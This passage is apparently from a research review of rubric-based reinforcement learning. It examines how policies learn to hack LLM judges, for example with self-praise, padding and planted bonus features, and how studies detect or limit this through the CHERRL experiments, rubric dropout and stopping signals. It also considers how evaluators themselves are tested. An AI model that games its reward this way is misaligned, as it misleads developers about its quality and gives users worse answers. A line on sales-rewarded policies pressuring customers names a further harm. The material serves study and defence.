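The last mistake could be dangerous, because ibuprofen is no substitute for aspirin in a heart attack. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4, one of the panel's members, described each error and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so the categories are a model's account of the errors. As an easy precaution, developers could split criteria that contain an "and", which would remove many opportunities for the first type of error.

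### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
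|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters against 2,086. They covered more but were worse in every other respect.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as an invented claim, carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list what a reply about chest pain should mention, but nobody can list every way it might mislead or ramble. If a policy adds a paragraph that satisfies a 5-point inclusion criterion but contains a false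 statement, it gains the full 5 points unless another criterion covers that statement. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, while its result on the avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of false claims barely changed with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. Showing that the rubrics caused the decline would require training policies on rubrics with a different balance, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work.

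The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions favour the original model's short replies. The result shows that two reasonable standards can lead to sharply different judgements of the same answers, and no doctors or patients said which standard they would use.

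The disagreement was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts. The judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of them, excluding ties, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. This may be because the trained model's answers were shorter on these prompts, at 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid, but those rubrics can't explain this difference because the policy never trained on them and these judges never saw them.

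A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### When hacking begins

In ordinary training nobody knows which faults a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by deliberately adding a known fault. Its test environment, CHERRL, takes a judge's ordinary score and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer itself. The bonus is large, since an answer counts as successful once its ordinary score passes 0.5. The software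 records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the total rises while the ordinary score stalls or falls.

They date the start of hacking to the first training step at which the gap between the total and ordinary scores has passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature has passed another. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and take the most common result. The policy was Qwen3-4B.

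| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction-following | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 20% of successful answers contain a blessing (odds of 0.25) and 10% of unsuccessful ones do (odds of 0.11). The odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in failures.

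Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature is found in good answers, it becomes more common as those answers do, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. With only six runs, other explanations are possible. How often the policy initially produces a feature probably matters too, since it can't be rewarded for something it never writes. The researchers say rarity is the likely reason that two further runs, one with blessings in instruction-following and one with a set format in medicine, showed no hacking.

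Hacking that starts late can still be harmful. Medical training without any bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for blessings. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, leaving the policy at 36.1, well below its score before training. A developer who checked for hacking only in the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

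Once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps in every run but one. The exception was the run with the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates when hacking began from the training records, without access to the separate scores. Its estimates for the six runs were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, and each used a judge with a single planted fault, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms or about judges with several faults.

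### Why errors near the top do the most harm

Some of a reward model's mistakes matter more than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the formula from the earlier example of warm and brisk letters. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as large as for one that scores 0.5. What the policy learns therefore depends almost entirely on the answers with the highest rewards.

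Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, so that their average is 0.5, and the reward model gives out the same scores but sometimes in the wrong order. Their formula then gives these averages after training, with β at 0.1:

| Reward model's ranking | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 0.90 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 |
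| Best half in reverse order | 0.60 |

Training loses almost none of its gain if the evaluator ranks the worst half of the answers in reverse order, but most of it if the evaluator reverses the best half. With a still weaker penalty, the last figure falls towards 0.5, which is no better than before training. Mixing up the order within the best tenth alone does little harm in this example because all of those answers are good.

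The answers that matter in training are those with the highest reward, and some of them may be bad. If a judge gives top marks to a padded reply, training favours that reply as strongly as a good one with the same marks.

Zhang and colleagues used the result to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt, and the rubric is used to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or revises criteria to capture what separates them. The process can repeat with the new top two. In one medical example, two excellent replies tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the reply must say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one reply met it.

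They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives the results for health prompts. A win means that GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to that of Qwen3-8B, a version of the same base model with further training.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version, from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One comparison of good answers (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 22.4% | 29.1% |
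| One comparison of better answers (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four comparisons of better answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four comparisons, answers from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The order was the same for finance and general prompts. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics or on a single comparison peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the last kind of rubric began to decline much later.

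GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison, but it makes the HealthBench results better evidence than the win rates. The refined rubrics also remained poor at the job they were designed for. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 48% to 49% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics refined using several models' answers were slightly less accurate on these pairs than those refined using answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but training with them produced a better policy, so accuracy in comparing the best answers can't be the whole explanation.

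Comparing excellent answers may also add few of the missing penalties. If none of the answers rambles or invents facts, comparing them gives no reason to forbid either. A criterion on urgent imaging, for example, gives an answer one more thing to include. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes to their health rubrics, the most common kind, at 16.7%, required an explicit statement or justification, and only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions.

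### Better judges and criteria for faults

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy and has the clearest results. It cut wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh in the Scale AI study. Developers who can't afford one for every answer can train a judge for the purpose, as He, Li and colleagues (2025) did at Meta in *AdvancedIF*. They fine-tuned a judge on people's decisions about whether answers met particular criteria. They also added criteria to every rubric to discourage known tricks, such as long passages in which the policy assesses its own answer.

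With this method, Llama 4 Maverick improved by 6.7 points on a test of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-written rubrics. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. He et al. report that the fine-tuned judge worked better than an ordinary prompted one and that the extra criteria helped. The 6.7 points also include the effect of a trained rubric generator, and o3-mini graded the test. The tasks all concern following instructions, where a rubric can list almost everything the user asked for, so omissions are less of a danger than in medical advice or a condolence letter.

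The extra criteria work only against tricks that developers already know about, although rubrics updated during training can add criteria as new tricks appear. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) proposes counting errors instead of merits. The reward is higher when the judge finds fewer faults, so padding that contains mistakes lowers it. The method suits tasks with no reference answer, where a good result has no visible faults and a judge can list and locate any that occur. The paper applies it to virtual try-on, in which a model produces a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment, and faults such as a missing sleeve or a changed face are easy to point out.

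Counting faults is still an untested idea for written answers. A letter to Amina that says only "I am sorry" contains no errors and would earn full reward, so the judge would also need criteria for what the letter must include. The judge would also have to notice false statements, which is harder than checking whether a topic appears.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

If the same criteria apply at every step, a trick that satisfies one of them earns reward every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by randomly leaving out some of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, whenever they calculated a reward. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that GRPO could still compare them, and drew a new selection at the next step.

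The two condolence letters from earlier show the effect. Letter A offers help but lectures on grief, and letter B does neither. With the full rubric, A leads 0.83 to 0.75. Without the criterion on help, B leads 1 to 0.78, and without the one on lecturing, A leads 1 to 0.70. Averaged over many steps, dropout doesn't change which criteria matter, but it makes the reward noisier for an answer whose lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four. If each criterion is left out at random half the time, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and haven't established it.

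Qwen3 models were trained on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, scored the models' answers to prompts from outside the training data. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
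|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. In science, the policy trained with half the criteria lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak scores barely differed, so stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better policy than using dropout and continuing to step 600.

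The smaller gains are also uncertain, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The largest gain in medicine was 3 points, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2 with half the criteria left out and 23.2 with none left out. When Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run, the policy scored 23.1, and the gain disappeared. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and smaller policies improved there too.

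Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If "well organised" and "clearly structured" are both in a rubric and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time, so a tidy template usually still gets some reward. A variant groups similarly worded criteria and leaves them out together, which raises the chance that both are absent to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons in the paper's tables. But the 2.8 comes from the weaker of the two repeated medical runs, and in the other pair of runs the variant scored 1.1 points lower.

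Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the average score in medicine. Yang and colleagues tested a version of POW3R, the reweighting method described earlier, and it averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Perhaps the method gives the most weight to the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training at the right moment requires a sign that the answers have begun to get worse. The training reward doesn't provide one, because in all four of the Scale AI runs it was highest at or near the end. A panel of expensive judges does, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap.

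They show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then measure how probable the policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric in view, and again with only the prompt:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap in log-probability is −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 45%, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap close to zero means that the policy writes much the same with or without the rubric.

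Answers that the model writes while seeing the rubric make a good target. By the panel's marks, the untrained model met 75% of the weighted medical criteria when it could see them and 25% when it couldn't, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The answers written with the rubric stayed about equally good throughout that training, so the gap didn't shrink merely because they got worse.

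In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below its highest value. Stopping where the training reward peaked left it 0.45% to 1.81% below. The gap was therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, but using it instead of the training reward made little difference in these runs.

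The gap can't reveal what a rubric leaves out, because the rubric defines the target the gap is measured against. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet the policy's answers had nearly tripled in length, and the judges without rubrics preferred the original policy.

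## How can we tell whether an evaluator is good?

Training with a good evaluator produces a policy whose answers help the people who use them. Measuring that directly is slow and expensive, so most researchers measure something easier, usually how often the evaluator picks the answer that someone labelled as better. An evaluator can do well on this measure and still produce a poor policy when used for training. The table lists four tests, starting with the least direct.

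| Test | What a good result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelled answers | The evaluator can pick out the better of several existing answers | The labels may have little to do with taste, and the policy may write answers unlike those in the test |
| Accuracy on single criteria | The judge applies a criterion correctly | The rubric may leave out what matters |
| Quality of the trained policy | Training with the evaluator improves answers | Whoever grades the policy may share the evaluator's faults |
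| Results in the world | The answers achieve their purpose | The result may have other causes, or may not be what the user wanted |

### Agreement with labelled answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, the best-known test of this kind. It gives the evaluator several answers to each of 1,865 prompts. In five of the six domains, one answer is right and three are wrong, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations with chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them.

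| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the request, while the others answer altered versions of it |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a set of safety rules requires |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the most common result, which a person then checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
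| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as "red" for a colour of the rainbow |

None of these domains requires the evaluator to choose between two good answers. Malik and colleagues wanted to test accuracy and regarded preferences as subjective. A Focus item based on Amina's letter might compare a real condolence letter with three letters for slightly different occasions. An evaluator with no sense of tone can still choose correctly by noticing that the other three don't match the request, as J1 learned to do. The top reward model in the paper scored 98.4% on Focus.

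Ties has the most in common with subjective tasks, because it tests whether an evaluator treats equally good answers alike. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 3.0 and 2.6, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 1.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the evaluator passes. Two equally good condolence letters should also get similar scores, but someone would first have to establish that they are equally good.

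The paper's standings cover models from 2025, so they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 compare. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small conventional reward model, led with 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Newer papers often use only part of the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties and reserves 500 of the remaining prompts to develop its method, so its averages aren't comparable with the original table, and only 60 prompts remain to test precise instructions.

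*JudgeBench* (2024) has even less to do with taste. Its 350 pairs of answers cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the better answer in each pair is the correct one. The judge sees each pair in both orders. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that in the original tests even strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and that reward models scored between 59% and 64%. GPT-4o has since reached 73.3% using criteria from Shen and colleagues' method, though with only 350 pairs the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

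A high score on either benchmark is good evidence that an evaluator can recognise errors, which matters for a legal memo or advice about chest pain. The score is only weak evidence that the evaluator can predict which of two competent letters people would prefer. Testing that requires labels based on people's choices, as in HelpSteer3 or WritingPreferenceBench, and disagreement between people limits the score an evaluator can reach.

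### Accuracy on single criteria

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, test the judge on one criterion at a time. Each item contains an instruction, an answer from one of nine open models, and a criterion that people wrote or checked. The judge has to decide whether the answer meets the criterion. People couldn't label thousands of such items cheaply, so language models did most of the work:

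1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) marked each answer against its whole rubric. Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges reconsidered each disputed criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into an easy set, which has 2,034 items.
3. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and decided the remaining cases. If these two agreed, the item went into a hard set, which has 1,452 items. If they didn't, the researchers dropped it.

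The table shows results on the hard set. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that answers met and its accuracy on criteria they missed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

The way the researchers built the hard set favors some judges over others. The set contains only items on which the four original judges disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on each item. If they repeated their verdicts, their average accuracy could not exceed 75%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were two of those judges. The top-ranked judge, o3, helped to decide the labels.

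Two people labelled a sample of 160 items and agreed with the models' labels 85% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score about 85% against such labels, and o3 may already be as good as this test can measure.

The comparisons between methods are more useful than the ranking. When GPT-4.1 gave written reasons for its verdicts, it was right 82.2% of the time judging each criterion separately and 70.4% judging the whole list at once. Without reasons, these figures fell to 75.5% and 63.4%. Judging criteria separately also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three judges marked the same answers against the whole list without giving reasons, their average scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With separate verdicts and reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%. A developer who changes judges can therefore still see a score rise by several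 points without any change in the policy.

Criteria about style and tone were no harder than average for three of the four judges that Pan and colleagues examined by type of criterion. This result may understate the difficulty of judging style and tone, because the researchers dropped items on which the last two models disagreed, and those may include the criteria that depend most on taste.

Even fairly accurate verdicts can produce unreliable rankings. Suppose one letter meets six of eight equally weighted criteria, another meets five, and a judge gets each verdict right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The better letter scores higher only about 56% of the time, the two tie about 24% of the time, and the worse letter wins about 19%. A larger difference between the letters would be easier to detect, but GRPO often compares answers that are about equally good.

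An evaluator may judge every criterion correctly and still have a bad rubric. In the Scale AI study of reward hacking, the policy trained with the strong judge met more of the medical criteria, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original policy.

### The policy it produces

A more direct test is to use the evaluator to improve answers and then measure their quality. Malik and colleagues first did this without any training. One model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, and for each of 113 reward models, the researchers kept the answer it scored highest. The quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

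Six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check, so this correlation says more about mathematics, code and facts than about letters. It also covers reward models of very different quality, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would to a developer choosing between the best ones. If the points scatter evenly around a straight line, and the best reward models' scores vary u times as much as the whole group's, the correlation among the best is

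$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With r = 0.87 and u = 1/3, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

Benchmark scores were less closely related to policy quality in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train the same policy with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained directly on preference pairs, which averaged 60.3. Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. The researchers reported the best saved version of each policy, so the results don't show how much each one would have deteriorated with further training.

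Older evidence is even less favourable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE test, found that among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning. This may have been because developers were tuning their models to the benchmark.

Studies of generative judges have also found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Among the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's final performance. In *Writing-Zero*, the policy trained with the less accurate evaluator wrote better on the researchers' own test. A developer can reasonably use benchmark accuracy to rule out bad evaluators, but has to train a policy with each of the good ones to choose between them.

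### When training and testing share a judge

Another language model, with another rubric, usually grades the trained policy's answers. If that model and rubric resemble the ones used in training, the evaluation becomes circular. Suppose training makes condolence letters 2 points better but also teaches the policy tricks that earn 6 points from the training judge. A test judge that gives the tricks no credit will show a gain of 2 points, one that gives them half credit will show 5, and the training judge will show 8. The developer can't tell from any one of these figures how much of the gain is real.

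Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that they are good evaluators. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four AI judges to grade 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian magistrate exams. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. They also gave nearly perfect scores to answers from models that had seen the official rubrics. This shows that the judges can recognise what a rubric requires, but all four could still share a fault, such as overvaluing confident prose. To check for shared faults, an experienced magistrate would have to grade the same answers independently.

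A single model family can also appear at several stages of an evaluation. For *LexRubric*, a test of Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid legal experts to write criteria, then scored answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes. They flagged a question for revision if the scores clearly contradicted the models' expected order of ability, and removed it if the rubric still failed to separate the answers. Another Qwen model served as the judge, and three more were among the 18 models ranked. This process favours questions on which larger Qwen models do better than smaller ones, although experts limited this bias by approving every revision.

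The choice of evaluator can matter more than the difference between two policies. In *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a legal answer scored 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric and 49 out of 80 with one. The rubric exposed missing statutes and gaps in the reasoning, so the lower score is probably fairer, but we would need a lawyer's independent grade to know how much fairer.

### Do models favour their own answers?

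Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, warn about an extreme case of circularity in an earlier test, DeepResearch Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test's criteria and reference answers, then scored far above the other models, with more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of four scales. Wang and colleagues attribute this to bias, which is plausible, but they didn't rerun the test with another model's criteria, so some of the lead may have been deserved.

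ProfBench itself separates the roles. Professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote the criteria for 80 tasks, spending 10 to 20 hours on each task. They also marked answers by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues then measured how much each AI judge overrated each writer, compared with the professionals:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i^{\text{judge}} - c_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

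Each verdict c is 1 for met and 0 for missed. A judge that is equally generous to all three writers doesn't distort their ranking, so the bias index is the highest of the three biases minus the lowest. The table gives these figures in percentage points.

| Judge | o3's answers | DeepSeek-R1's answers | Grok 4's answers | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low reasoning effort | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
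| DeepSeek-R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 1.6 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Of the three models that judged their own answers, only o3 favoured its own most. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 each favoured the other's most. Each figure is based on roughly 1,200 verdicts, so differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that judges favour some writers over others than that they reliably favour themselves.

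More reasoning often increased the imbalance. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored o3, another OpenAI model, more generously. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may strengthen self-preference. They reduced the index to 0.5 by using high effort only for physics, chemistry and style criteria, where it helped most.

ProfBench measured these small biases using precise criteria written by experts. Only 3% of the criteria concern style, and when other professionals marked some of the same answers, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly. A criterion such as "the letter is moving" leaves much more room for a model to favour its own way of writing.

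### Results in the world

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared a rubric's scores with whether customers paid. They studied a Chinese matchmaking company whose consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. Of these conversations, 25 had led to a payment.

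| Score | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Judging when to press on and when to pause | 0.354 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| All seven, with equal weights | 0.272 |
| All seven, with weights adjusted to the results | 0.351 |

Two of the qualities predicted payment better than the equally weighted total did. Training a policy on that total would reward it as much for remembering details as for timing its questions well, although memory was almost unrelated to sales.

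The estimates are rough because they come from 60 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.24 to 0.27 for memory and about 0.13 to 0.57 for finding out needs. The adjusted weights were tested on the same conversations they came from, so 0.351 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues say their findings concern the rubric and not the judge's accuracy, but a judge that scored memory inaccurately would also produce a correlation near zero. Customers who already intend to pay may also describe their needs more fully, which would raise the consultant's score even though the consultant didn't cause the sale.

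Such a study can easily mislead. In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, higher-scoring conversations led to fewer sales, largely because the pilot mixed human consultants with an AI one and the researchers had taken the human examples from completed transactions.

An evaluator also has to be tested against the right outcome. The company wants payments, but a parent may be better off without the subscription. A policy rewarded for sales could learn to pressure people, and its rising conversion rate would look like success.

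In medicine, an equivalent study would follow what people do after reading the advice. For the man with chest pain, the important result is whether he gets treatment in time. Few such cases occur in any one trial, so researchers might instead ask volunteers to read a reply and say what they would do next. Even then, if 70% of volunteers would call an ambulance after reading the old policy's reply and 75% after reading the new one's, a trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to include cases where no ambulance is needed, because otherwise a policy could succeed by sending everyone to hospital.

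Researchers could judge a legal memo by how much a supervising lawyer changes it before sending it, and by whether anyone later finds an error in it. Lawyers may overlook errors in fluent drafts, so someone else would need to check a sample of memos thoroughly. A court's decision is a poor measure of a memo's quality, because a good memo may tell a client to give up a weak case.

For condolence letters, researchers could ask bereaved people which of two letters they would rather have received. Counting how often senders use a draft unchanged is easier, but it measures the sender's satisfaction. Sales and reading time would be similarly poor measures of a story's quality, since people can keep reading a story without being glad afterward that they read it.

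### A plan for one task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a rubric-based evaluator trains a policy to write better legal memos than the same judge does with no rubric. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Set aside 400 client questions that nobody has used to train a model, write a rubric or decide when to stop training.
2. Train four policies with each reward, changing only the random seed, and fix the stopping rule in advance.
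3. Pair each rubric-trained policy with one of the others, and have each pair answer 100 of the questions. Give both the same word limit, and sample again if their lengths differ by more than 10%.
4. Show the two memos to a practising lawyer in random order, without saying which policy wrote which. The lawyer picks the one they would rather send and marks any serious legal error.
5. Have an AI judge compare the same memos, using a model family that had no part in the policies, the rubrics or the reward.

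The word limit matters because length seems to explain about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers in JudgmentBench. But the limit could hide a policy's tendency to write overly long answers, so the developer should repeat the comparison on a smaller scale without it.

A study with more comparisons can detect smaller differences. The table gives the margin of error for a result near 50%, and its last column gives the true win rate that a study would detect 80% of the time.

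| Comparisons | Margin of error | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 16 points | 72% |
| 100 | 10 points | 64% |
| 400 | 5 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 54% |

Li and colleagues had only 38 human comparisons for their expert-aligned rubrics. These were enough because the results were so one-sided, but 38 would be far too few to tell two good policies apart.

More comparisons help little if the developer trains each policy only once, because one run may have been lucky. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 400 comparisons of a single pair, the margin of error is about 9 points, and unlimited comparisons would only reduce it to about 8. Spreading the same 400 comparisons over four pairs reduces the margin to about 6.

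At JudgmentBench's median cost of about $6 per comparison, the lawyers would cost around $2,400. One lawyer per pair is enough to estimate the overall win rate, since a new question usually adds more information than a second opinion on an old one. Checking the AI judge on individual memos requires a more reliable standard than one lawyer's judgement. Nagl describes a 1968 study of 17 American law professors in which one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five would reach 0.87. The developer could have four more lawyers judge 50 of the pairs and compare the AI judge with the majority of the five.

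If the AI judge agrees with that majority about as often as a single lawyer does, the developer can use it to compare further versions of the policy. If the judge favours the rubric-trained policy much more strongly than the lawyers do, it probably shares some of the training judge's faults. Serious errors need to be counted separately, because a policy can win most comparisons and still occasionally give ruinous advice. Even if the lawyers find no serious errors in 400 memos from the rubric-trained policies, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%.
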